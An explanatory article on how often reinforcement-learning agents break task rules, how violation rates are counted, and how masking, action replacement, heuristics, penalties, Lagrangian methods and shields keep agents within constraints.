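# How Often Reinforcement-Learning Agents Break Rules, and How Well Masking, Heuristics and Reward Penalties Prevent It

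## Rules, rewards and the ways to keep an agent within the rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the correct answers. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts so that well-rated behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Dota 2, control robots and run the cooling plants of large buildings. Most such tasks have rules. A board game allows only certain moves, and a chiller has a range of acceptable temperatures. An agent that starts without knowing the rules will break them unless something stops it. How often it breaks them and what prevents it from doing so depend on the kind of rule and on when a safeguard intervenes.

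### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

*Taxi*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice tasks, describes a small teaching example that covers nearly everything needed here. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid, and a passenger waiting at one of four marked stops wants to go to another. The taxi has six actions: moving in each of four directions, picking up the passenger, and dropping the passenger off. It may pick up only where the passenger is waiting.

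The state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the taxi, it consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (four stops, or inside the taxi) and the destination (four stops), which makes 500 combinations. After each action, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a reward. An ordinary step earns −1, a delivery +20, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off −10. An episode is one run of the task, which here ends with the delivery or, under the usual time limit, after 200 steps.

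The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A trip of 13 legal actions returns 8, because the first twelve actions earn −1 each and the last earns +20. One illegal pick-up along the way lowers the return to −2. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, at a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner.

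A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field's key concepts, describes the usual construction for tasks with a short list of possible actions. A neural network takes in the state and puts out one score, or logit, per action. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

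probability of action a = exp(score of a) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all actions

The agent picks its action at random according to these probabilities. If all six of the taxi's scores are equal, each action has a one-in-six chance. Training raises the scores of actions that led to high returns and lowers the others.

Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. If training has pushed the score of an illegal pick-up 5 points below the other five scores, and those five are equal, the agent will still choose the pick-up about once in 740 decisions.

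### Why exploration breaks rules

An agent learns what an action does only by trying it, so at the start it has no information about which actions are illegal. In the taxi task, the passenger never begins inside the taxi, so a drop-off is always illegal as a first move. A pick-up is legal only if the taxi starts on the passenger's square, a 1 in 25 chance. A first move chosen uniformly at random from the six actions therefore breaks a rule with probability 1/6 + (1/6 × 24/25), or about 33%.

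Even an agent that has learned the task keeps breaking rules as long as it explores. A common scheme, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Every action therefore keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, which *Reinforcement Learning* counts as a defect of the scheme. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a tutorial on the same task, sets ε to 0.1. With that setting, an unprotected agent has at least a 1 in 30 chance of breaking a rule on each step wherever pick-up and drop-off are both illegal, which is most of the grid. Designers can shrink ε towards zero over time, but this doesn't prevent the early violations.

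Invalid actions are a bigger problem in larger tasks. A network has a fixed number of outputs, so designers usually combine the actions of all states into one list, most of which does not apply at any given moment. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give the example of Dota 2, a team battle game whose list has 1,837,080 entries. An action drawn at random from that list is usually invalid, such as buying an item without enough gold.

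When the taxi agent attempts an illegal pick-up, it only loses points, because the environment blocks the action and nothing moves. A robot arm or a power grid may not block illegal actions, so attempted and executed violations need separate counts.

### Rules on actions, limits on states, and budgets

The taxi's rule applies to a single action, and anyone who knows the state can tell immediately whether that action is legal. But what counts as illegal depends partly on the definition. Gymnasium applies the 10-point penalty only to illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, while the task's list of valid actions also excludes driving into a wall, which only wastes a step.

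Some rules limit the action itself, and others limit what the action leads to. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that must follow both kinds as it chooses settings for a building's cooling plant. Chiller temperatures, for example, must stay between 40 and 52 °F. This is an action constraint, and software can guarantee it by never offering the agent a temperature outside that range. The plant also has observation constraints, which limit later sensor readings, and the system can only predict whether an action will break them. It generates candidate actions, estimates the future readings for each with several models, and discards the candidates that seem likely to break a limit. The filter becomes more cautious the more the models' predictions differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which reviews the live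 trials in two buildings, adds that the agent returns control to the building's existing control routine when it has no safe action left.

A third kind of limit applies to a running total. *ActSafe* (2024) uses a cost budget of 25 per episode in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. An agent may not break this limit by colliding once, but it will if it keeps colliding.

The standard framework for this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each state and action, separate from the reward, and a threshold for that cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the cost within the threshold. In the taxi example, each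 illegal action has a cost of 1, and the threshold is zero.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the constraint. Some limit the accumulated cost, some limit visits to a set of unsafe states, and some limit the cost at every step. They also differ in whether the limit must hold on average or with probability 1. For example, if the limit is 25 per episode, a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets the limit on average but exceeds it half the time. A limit on an average can still bound the probability of a violation, because the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in one. If a designer holds that expected number to 0.01 per episode, the chance that an episode contains an unsafe step is at most 1%.

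A hard limit allows no violations, while a soft one allows them but penalises them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort methods along similar lines in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With soft constraints, the agent may try any action and learns from the consequences. Probabilistic methods restrict the agent using estimated risks and sometimes miss an unsafe action. Methods with hard guarantees allow only verified actions, both during and after training. A rule and its enforcement can differ in strictness. The taxi's rule is hard because nobody can pick up a passenger who is not there, but a 10-point penalty is a soft way to teach it.

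### Six ways to enforce a rule

When the taxi is on an open square two moves from the waiting passenger, pick-up and drop-off are forbidden and the four directions are permitted. Several of the methods below rely on a check that Krasowski and colleagues call a safety function, which returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in the current state and 0 otherwise. For the taxi, the check compares a few positions, but for a drone it has to cover every state the action might lead to and confirm that a safe continuation exists from each, which takes a model of the drone and its surroundings. By their definition, the check may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one.

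Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The software replaces their scores with a large negative number (Huang and Ontañón's example is −100,000,000), so softmax gives them a probability of almost zero. If two of six equally likely actions are forbidden, the probability of each remaining action rises from one in six to one in four. In the taxi task, each state comes with a mask, a list of six ones and zeros. An oracle mask comes from the true rules, whereas a learned mask is predicted by a trained model and can be wrong.

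Action replacement lets the agent choose any action, but replaces a forbidden choice before the agent carries it out. If the taxi agent chooses "pick up" when that is forbidden, a filter substitutes a permitted action, which can be chosen at random or by a fixed fallback controller.

Action projection also corrects the action after the agent has chosen it, but it substitutes the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. This makes little sense for the taxi's current actions, since "north" is no closer to "pick up" than "east" is. It would make sense if the agent also set the taxi's speed. With a limit of 50, a proposed speed of 63 would become 50.

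Heuristic guidance uses a hand-written rule of thumb, such as "drive towards the passenger, and do not try a pick-up until you are there". The rule can narrow the agent's options, override its choice, or serve as advice that it may learn to ignore. The rule need not be exact; driving straight towards the passenger, for example, will sometimes end at a wall.

A fixed invalid-action penalty leaves every action available but subtracts a set amount, such as the taxi's 10 points, each time the agent chooses a forbidden one. The agent has to make the mistake to learn from it. Penalties are one form of reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to steer learning. Other forms reward progress, such as getting closer to the passenger.

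The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with one that adjusts itself. The designer sets a budget, say an average of 0.5 illegal actions per episode, and the algorithm subtracts a weight λ times the cost from the reward. It updates the weight as it goes:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − budget), never below zero

With a step size of 0.1 and an average of 3 illegal actions, the weight λ rises by 0.25. It falls once the average drops below 0.5. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

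The methods ask for quite different knowledge at the outset.

| Method | Where it acts | What the designer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Before the choice | The permitted actions in every state the agent reaches, or a model that predicts them |
| Replacement | After the choice, before execution | A check for the proposed action, and at least one permitted substitute |
| Projection | After the choice, before execution | A check, a measure of distance between actions, and a way to find the nearest permitted one |
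| Heuristic guidance | Before the choice, after it, or through learning, depending on the design | A rule of thumb from someone who knows the task |
| Fixed penalty | Only through learning | A way to detect violations when they occur, and the size of the penalty |
| Lagrangian method | Only through learning | A way to measure cost when it occurs, and a budget |

Much of the appeal of penalties is in the last two rows. Penalties don't require a model of what an action will do, only a signal after the action has had its effect.

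Designers can also combine methods. With replacement and projection, they must decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose the agent proposed a pick-up and the filter sent the taxi north instead. Krasowski and colleagues list four options. The algorithm can record the pick-up with the reward for driving north, record the pick-up with an added penalty, record the move north as if the agent had chosen it, or keep both the second and third records. They expect the first option to suit algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own choices, and the third to suit algorithms that can learn from any source of actions. Bista argues more firmly that value estimates should follow the executed action, since otherwise the algorithm credits outcomes to actions that never happened. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bista's argument is about estimating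 returns and the case for the first option is about updating the policy. The choice also affects rule-keeping, because the first option gives an illegal proposal the same reward as its legal substitute, which leaves the agent little reason to stop proposing it.

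## How violations are counted

Papers on reinforcement learning often report rule-breaking as one percentage, called the violation rate. The term does not specify what the researchers counted or what they divided it by, and either choice can make the result several times larger or smaller.

In an invented example, a taxi agent drives ten episodes of 20 steps each. Seven episodes contain no illegal action, two contain one illegal drop-off each, and one contains eight illegal pick-ups. Every episode also includes one legal pick-up and one legal drop-off. Each illegal action has a cost of 1, and the designer allows a cost budget of 2 per episode.

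| Measure | Formula | Value for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | violations ÷ steps | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
| Episodes with a violation | episodes with at least one violation ÷ all episodes | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| Episodes over budget | episodes whose cost exceeds the budget ÷ all episodes | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| Mean cost | total cost ÷ episodes | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
| Size of the breach | total excess over the budget ÷ episodes over budget | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 |
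| Breaches per constraint | violations of a rule ÷ occasions on which the rule applied | pick-ups 8 ÷ 18 = 44%, drop-offs 2 ÷ 12 = 17% |
| Intervention rate | steps at which a filter changed the action ÷ steps | 10 ÷ 200 = 5%, if the filter changes only these actions |

### The measures in use

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a study of filters that correct unsafe actions, plots the running total of violations against the number of steps. The slope of the curve is the number of violations per step, so the plot shows how that rate changes during training.

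Other papers count episodes, but with different thresholds. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on puzzles such as Sudoku and count an episode if it contains at least one forbidden action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adjust the Lagrangian penalty weight with a technique from control engineering and count an episode only if its total cost exceeds a budget of 25. Both papers call the result a violation rate, but a rate of 40% would describe very different agents in each.

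*CSPO* (2026), which presents another method for learning under a cost limit, counts violations by a coarser unit, the training epoch. An epoch covers many episodes and counts as a violation only if their average cost exceeds the limit. If the taxi's ten episodes made up one epoch, their average cost of 1 would be within the limit, so the violation rate would be zero.

Mean cost per episode doesn't require a cut-off, but it can combine different kinds of quantities. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine planning and scheduling problems from industry. In its model of a chemical plant, the cost of a step includes the number of stock levels outside their limits, the number of tasks running without the necessary equipment, and a weighted measure of how far the software had to change the agent's proposed batches. Because this adds counts to amounts of material, readers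 can't convert a mean cost of 30 into a number of broken rules.

The reported size of a breach also depends on what the excess is divided by. Zhang and colleagues define it as the average excess over the budget among the episodes that went over, but some of their results do not fit that definition. In one row, 65.52% of training episodes exceed the budget of 25, the size of the breach is 12.53, and the mean cost is 35.03. By the definition, the mean cost could be at most 25 + 0.6552 × 12.53, or about 33.2. The figures would fit if the researchers divided the excess by all episodes, in which case the average breach in the violating episodes was about 19 rather than 12.53. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, averages the excess over the whole of training and divides it by the budget, so a value of 0.5 means an average overshoot of half the budget.

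Breaches per constraint take account of how often the agent had the chance to break a rule. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, check robot arms against rules such as keeping a stable grasp until release. They call each occasion on which a rule comes into force a triggered event, and they report

violations per triggered event = violations of the rule ÷ triggered events

A robot that drops 5 objects in 100 grasps has five times as many violations as one that drops 1 in 10, but half the violation rate. Huang and colleagues also divide the number of time steps spent in violation by the number of triggered events, which distinguishes brief violations from long ones. A standard monitor for such rules stays in its failed state after the first violation, so they use one that resets once the robot has recovered and can record a second drop in the same episode.

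Krasowski and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of steps in an episode at which the safety function altered the action. This can overstate how often the agent proposed something unsafe, because their check may also reject safe actions. The definition doesn't work for masking, where the agent never gets to propose a forbidden action. For masks, they use the same name for a different ratio, the average size of the set of permitted actions during an episode divided by its size when the system is at rest in its target position. The two numbers should not be compared, because a high value of the first means that the safety function often altered the agent's actions, while a high value of the second means that the mask left the agent a lot of freedom.

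The rate also depends on how runs are averaged. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, divides the total number of interventions across all runs by the total number of steps. If a supervisor intervenes 5 times in a run of 10 steps and once in a run of 190, this pooled rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%, while the average of the two runs' rates is about 25%.

### Small rates and zero counts

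A small rate per step can mean a large rate per episode. If each step independently carries a probability p of a violation, then over n steps

share of episodes with at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of violating a rule at each step and an episode lasts 200 steps, the taxi's time limit, the chance of an episode with no violations is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% contain at least one. For only 1% of episodes to contain a violation, the agent would have to average about one violation per 20,000 steps.

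This calculation assumes that violations occur independently, but they can also come in runs. A robot that strays into a forbidden zone, for example, may need 40 steps to get out. A rate of 1% over 200 steps means an average of two violating steps per episode. If all violations came in runs of 40 steps, with at most one run per episode, only 5% of episodes would contain any, compared with 87% if violations were independent. A paper that reports only the rate per step therefore does not show how many episodes contain violations.

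An agent that breaks no rules in a test may still have a true violation rate above zero. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of episodes has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent episodes without a violation. After 300 clean episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1%. For any test without violations, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes.

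Many tests are much shorter. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses 100 test episodes by default, and zero violations in 100 episodes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Ramanujam and colleagues use ten, for which the limit would be 26%. Most of their tasks are also deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same effects, and their results vary little between test episodes. Their ten episodes therefore provide less information than ten independent ones would. Showing that the rate is exactly zero requires a proof, and the result holds only if the proof's assumptions do.

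### Training or testing

An agent that learns from its mistakes makes most of them early, so the number of violations depends heavily on when they are counted. Han and colleagues count them during training. Testing only the finished agent would leave out the violations it made while learning, which is reasonable for a simulated puzzle but not for a robot that trains in a real workshop.

*CSPO* counts violations only after the first 30% of training. Suppose an agent trains for 100 epochs and exceeds its limit in all of the first 30 and in 7 of the remaining 70. Its violation rate is 37% over the whole of training, but 10% under *CSPO*'s rule.

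In *CRAX*, all the methods met the cost limit at the end of training on a task with a simulated humanoid robot, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. A table of final results would not show this difference. Ramanujam and colleagues found large gaps between costs at the end of training and in evaluation for several algorithms, so the last point on a training curve cannot replace a separate test.

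### Attempted or executed

The taxi agent can attempt an illegal pick-up but cannot execute one. Its attempts are still worth counting because they show whether it has learned the rule. Krasowski and colleagues report safety violations for unprotected agents and intervention rates for protected ones. A protected agent may execute no violations but still choose an unsafe action at every fifth step, so its safety depends on the filter correcting it.

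A cost can also include attempts that never took effect. In Ramanujam and colleagues' chemical plant, an agent might propose a batch of 80 units when the stock is enough for only 50. The software runs a batch of 50, so the plant never exceeds its stock, but the agent still incurs a cost for the difference of 30. Anyone who reads that cost as a record of what happened in the plant will overestimate the harm.

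### Average or worst seed

Researchers usually repeat a training run with several seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, and report the average, which can hide a single bad run. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds. For one of their comparison methods, on a task in which a legged robot presses buttons, they report a violation rate of 2.24% with a spread of 5.01 percentage points. If the spread is a standard deviation, as is usual, four of the runs must have had practically no violations and the fifth a rate of about 11%.

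No run in that experiment had a violation rate near 2%. Someone who trained and deployed one agent this way would get either an agent that rarely exceeds its budget or one that exceeds it in one in nine episodes. The worst seed's violation rate is more useful to them, although with only five seeds, the worst possible rate may be higher.

### What the environment does with a forbidden action

An environment can ignore a forbidden action, replace it, ask for another one, or end the game. *MINDGAMES* (2026) documents all of these in one competition, in which agents built on language models played against each other in four text games, each with its own way of handling invalid actions.

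| Game | Invalid action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (two players divide troops among battlefields) | Wrong format, or more troops than allowed | The player may retry, but two invalid actions in a row lose the game |
| Three-player Prisoner's Dilemma (players choose to cooperate or defect) | Any invalid decision | The environment substitutes "cooperate" and play continues |
| Codenames (players give one-word clues to secret words) | A clue that reveals a secret word | The game ends at once and counts as a forfeit |
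| Codenames | Some other malformed actions | The environment skips the turn |
| Secret Mafia (villagers look for hidden killers) | An invalid vote | The player may retry, but two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player |
| Secret Mafia | An invalid action by the detective or doctor | The environment corrects it silently |

The same agent, with the same error rate, can have very different forfeit rates depending on how the environment handles errors. Suppose an agent gets the format wrong in 10% of its attempts, independently each time, and plays nine rounds per game. If the first error ends the game, the agent forfeits 61% of its games. If it may retry once in each round, it forfeits only when it makes two errors in the same round, which happens in under 9% of games. If the environment substitutes a legal move, the agent never forfeits.

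*MINDGAMES* reports no errors in 7,556 Prisoner's Dilemma games, but the competition's organisers attribute this partly to the automatic correction. The record is therefore weaker evidence of a tiny error rate than the arithmetic for zero counts would imply, and a larger sample would not help. The published logs keep the agents' raw outputs, so an analyst could still count the attempted violations.

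In games with several players, each violation must also be attributed to the player who committed it. If six players each independently made an error in 11% of games, about half of all games would contain an error. *MINDGAMES* therefore separates the errors an agent caused from those it witnessed. The top-ranked small model in Secret Mafia caused errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made at least one error in 129, so the share of games containing an error would have been almost useless for judging that agent. The organisers also discarded games in which an agent ran out of time, so the error rates exclude both those failures and the games in which they occurred.

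### Violations and task performance

An agent can break no rules and still fail its task. A taxi that drives in circles for 200 steps never attempts an illegal pick-up, so its violation rate is zero, but its return is −200 and it never picks up the passenger.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, build this problem into their measures. Their benchmark gives a robot arm 97 tasks that it can complete safely or unsafely. In one of them, a bottle rests on a coffee can that the robot has to move to a plate. A robot that simply moves the can will complete the task and knock over the bottle. For each attempt the benchmark records whether the robot succeeded and whether it broke the safety condition, which gives

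success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

Luo and colleagues' main measure is the safe success rate, the share of attempts that succeed without breaking the safety condition. The violation rate is separate and also counts violations in failed attempts. They warn that a robot can achieve a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. Suppose one robot never moves, while another succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and breaks the condition in 20, including 15 of the successes. The motionless robot has a violation rate of 0%, compared with 20% for the other, but its safe success rate is also 0%, compared with 65%.

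Real agents can also break fewer rules and still perform poorly. On the smallest Sudoku tested by Han and colleagues, a method that learns to filter actions broke the rules in 5.9% of episodes, compared with 14.9% for an ordinary learner, but it ended with a reward of −0.8, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary learner. Ramanujam and colleagues found that P3O, a penalty-based algorithm, kept within its cost budget in three of their environments but reached what they call reasonable optimality in none. That standard requires a low cost and a reward within 35% of the best possible.

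They also compare algorithms on both scales at once. An algorithm stays in the running if no other has both a higher reward and a lower cost. To choose among those that remain, they rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1 and compute

score = α × reward − (1 − α) × cost

for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. The method makes the trade-off visible, but the rescaling has a price, which they acknowledge. It can shrink a large difference in violations and so favour algorithms with high rewards. For a hard rule, it is safer to require zero violations first and compare rewards afterwards.

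### Violation rate and share of failures

How often an agent breaks rules is a different question from how many of its failures come from breaking them. The violation rate divides by all episodes, and the share of failures divides by the failed ones:

share of failures = failures caused by violations ÷ all failures

Here is an invented agent before and after further training, in a game where any illegal move loses at once.

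| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost through an illegal move | 200 | 60 |
| Lost in other ways | 300 | 40 |
| Violation rate per game | 20% | 6% |
| Share of failures caused by violations | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |

The agent now breaks the rules less than a third as often, yet illegal moves account for a larger share of its defeats because its other losses have fallen even more. The share can also fall when the agent breaks the rules just as often. If the original agent had still lost 200 games through illegal moves but 600 in other ways, the share would have been 25% instead of 40%.

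Between the two stages of the *MINDGAMES* competition, the proportion of Codenames games with a recorded failure fell from 85.4% to 38.6%, while the share of those failures that were rule violations rose from 94% to 100%. Some games in the first stage failed because they ran out of turns, but none did in the second. "Failure" here covers games that broke down or ran out of turns, not those that a team lost to better opponents. If those defeats were counted as failures, the share of rule violations would be lower.

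Saying that a violation caused a loss also requires evidence. An illegal clue that ends a game clearly decides the outcome, but when the environment replaces an illegal move with a legal one and the player loses ten moves later, the violation may not have affected the result. To find out, a researcher would have to replay the game from the illegal move, substituting a legal move that the agent chose itself.

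## Theory: what blocking forbidden actions guarantees

A filter that blocks forbidden actions can keep even an untrained agent within its rules, because the filter works regardless of what the agent has learned. Researchers have proved this for masking, replacement and projection, under conditions that a physical system may not meet. A separate question is whether an agent can still learn properly when a filter interferes with its choices. For masking, a small example is enough to answer this.

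### How masking changes what the agent learns

Huang and Ontañón use an example with four actions, a₀ to a₃. The episode ends after one action, and every action earns a reward of 1. The network gives each action a score of 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25.

Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms they study, adjust the scores after each episode. The adjustment is the return multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. This gradient has one number per score, which shows how fast the logarithm rises as that score rises. For softmax, the numbers are

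chosen action: 1 − its probability
every other action: −(that action's probability)

If the agent picks a₀, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], so training raises a₀'s score and lowers the other three scores. Now suppose a₂ is forbidden and a mask blocks it.

| | a₀ (chosen) | a₁ | a₂ (forbidden) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
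| Probability with the mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

The mask redistributes a₂'s probability among the other actions and sets a₂'s gradient to zero. The update therefore does not directly teach the agent about a₂, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

Huang and Ontañón use the policy gradient theorem to show that the masked update is still valid. The theorem says that an update of this form follows the gradient of the expected return as long as the action probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's weights. In each state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, and the theorem applies to the masked policy, which chooses the actions. The argument requires the mask to depend only on the state and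 not on the weights being trained, but the mask doesn't have to be correct. If it wrongly blocks the best action, the agent still learns properly, but only to do as well as it can with the remaining actions.

The software must use the masked probabilities both to choose an action and to compute the update. Huang and Ontañón use the term "naive masking" for drawing the action from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones. In their example, every action earns the same reward, so changing the scores cannot raise the return and the average update should be zero. Proper masking gives zero, but the naive update, averaged over the three permitted actions, is about [0.08, 0.08, −0.25, 0.08]. This lowers the score of the forbidden action, a₂. A designer may welcome that effect, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the return.

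Algorithms that learn the value of each action need a similar correction. They estimate an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Krasowski and colleagues choose the best next action only from the permitted ones, since otherwise the estimate could include the value of an action that the mask never allows.

### Why one verified action leads to another

The guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues give for masking, replacement and projection depends on a strict definition. Their safety function approves an action only if every state it could lead to breaks no rule and offers at least one verified action in turn. A state is verified if it has at least one verified action. An agent that starts in a verified state can then stay within the rules until the episode ends, which they prove by induction:

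1. The starting state is verified, so it has at least one verified action.
2. Suppose the agent has reached a verified state. The filter lets only a verified action take effect. By definition, every state that could follow obeys the rules and is also verified.
3. The agent is therefore in a verified state again, and the argument repeats until the episode ends. The last state only has to obey the rules, because no action follows it.

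Masking, replacement and projection can all work at every step because at least one verified action is always available. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds throughout training, including when the agent still acts randomly.

An action counts as verified only if more verified actions follow it, and designers have two ways to avoid this apparent circularity. They can compute in advance a set of states that the system can always stay inside, whatever the disturbances, and approve any action that keeps it there. Or they can predict at each step which states might follow and look for a plan that ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at a standstill. If the search fails at the next step, the system carries out the rest of the previous plan.

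### Dead ends and shields

A filter that checks only the next state can lead an agent into a dead end. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre hot-water tank where an agent opens and closes the inflow valve. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

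Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for some time, and a mask looks one second ahead. Opening the valve brings the level to 97 litres at most, so the mask permits it. In the worst case, this happens next:

| Second | Level at the start | If the valve is open | If the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 97 litres, permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | 97 | 99 litres, permitted | Breaks the three-second rule |
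| 3 | 99 | 101 litres, overflow | Breaks the three-second rule |

In the third second, both actions break a rule, so the agent has no permitted action left, even though the mask has blocked every forbidden action up to that point. The mistake was to open the valve at 95 litres. Opening it leads to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres, so the filter that Alshiekh and colleagues compute blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres.

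They call this filter a shield, and they compute it by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses the next observation, within the limits of a simplified model, and the agent chooses the action. The agent wins if it never breaks a rule. The winning region contains every state from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. It is usually found by starting with all the states that break no rule, removing those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeating until nothing changes. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

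Alshiekh and colleagues' preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which amounts to masking, while their post-posed shield replaces forbidden choices. They prove that both shields always leave at least one action available and block an action only when, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow no matter what the agent did afterwards.

They also show that learning still converges. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary ones converges here too. This generally requires that the agent can observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open, and that the way the shield picks replacements doesn't change over time. In one of their experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed as it learned to drive around a block, while an unshielded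 one was still crashing at the end of training.

Solving a game requires a simple model, which designers often lack. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an emulator of old video games to search possible futures up to a fixed number of steps, and blocks actions that lead to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent every violation of the rules it classes as simple, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. In *Bowling*, however, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. Longer searches quickly become impractical because, with 18 possible actions per step, there are 5,832 three-step sequences but about 3.6 trillion ten-step sequences.

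*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes simulating the future in a learned model and adding a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step. This extends the search further into the future, but the agent's safety then depends on the accuracy of both the model and the estimate.

### What the guarantee rests on

The induction proof depends on a correct safety function, which relies on several assumptions about the system and its rules.

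The model must include everything the real system can do, because the guarantee no longer holds once the environment departs from it. If the tank's inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second but the model's maximum is 2, opening the valve at 93 litres may bring the level to 100.5. When Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game, they count such departures as wins for the agent, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

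A hard guarantee requires a known limit on disturbances. For a drone, the safety function might be valid only if gusts of wind never exceed a certain strength. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, there is some chance that it will exceed any limit, and Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are then generally not possible.

Sensors must be accurate to within a known margin. If the gauge shows 93 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will allow the opening that leads to an overflow. If the gauge can be wrong by 2 litres, the shield would have to block the opening at any reading above 91.

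At least one action must be permitted in every state. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most shielding methods can run into states where no action satisfies all the rules. Rules that seem harmless separately can conflict. For example, Kim and colleagues use a rule against returning to recently visited places to stop a robot from driving in loops. At the end of a narrow corridor, that rule would prevent the robot from turning back, while the rule against collisions would prevent it from going forward.

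They therefore check before deployment that a permitted action exists for every possible observation and history, a property called realizability. If the check fails, the designer has to change the system or its rules. For some rules about continuous quantities, the check might never finish, so they limit themselves to rules for which the current state and action fully determine the relevant part of the next state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the reasoning to environments where an adversary chooses among the allowed transitions. It proves that a shield is realizable if the actions it permits always keep the agent in states where it still permits an action, whatever the adversary does.

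Software can also fail to find a permitted action even when one exists. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the projection step without a solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback.

Finally, the written rule must match what its designer intended. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line and must never go below zero. Their rule, "if the position is below 1, the step must not be below −1", permits a step of −0.8 from position 0.5, which takes the agent to −0.3. They describe the rule as highly simplified, and a correct version is easy to write (the position plus the step must be at least zero). But a shield could enforce their version perfectly and still let the agent go below zero.

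Designers also weaken rules on purpose. An automated car can't stop every other driver from hitting it, so many proofs leave out collisions that others cause, and a car that never breaks such a rule may still have collisions. Some filters cover only part of an action. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments with a strategy game, each action had eight components and the mask covered two of them, so masked agents could still choose invalid actions.

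### The cost of caution

Designers can make a safety function more cautious to allow for a poor model or a bad sensor, but it then rejects more safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that too much caution leaves an automated car stopped at the side of the road forever.

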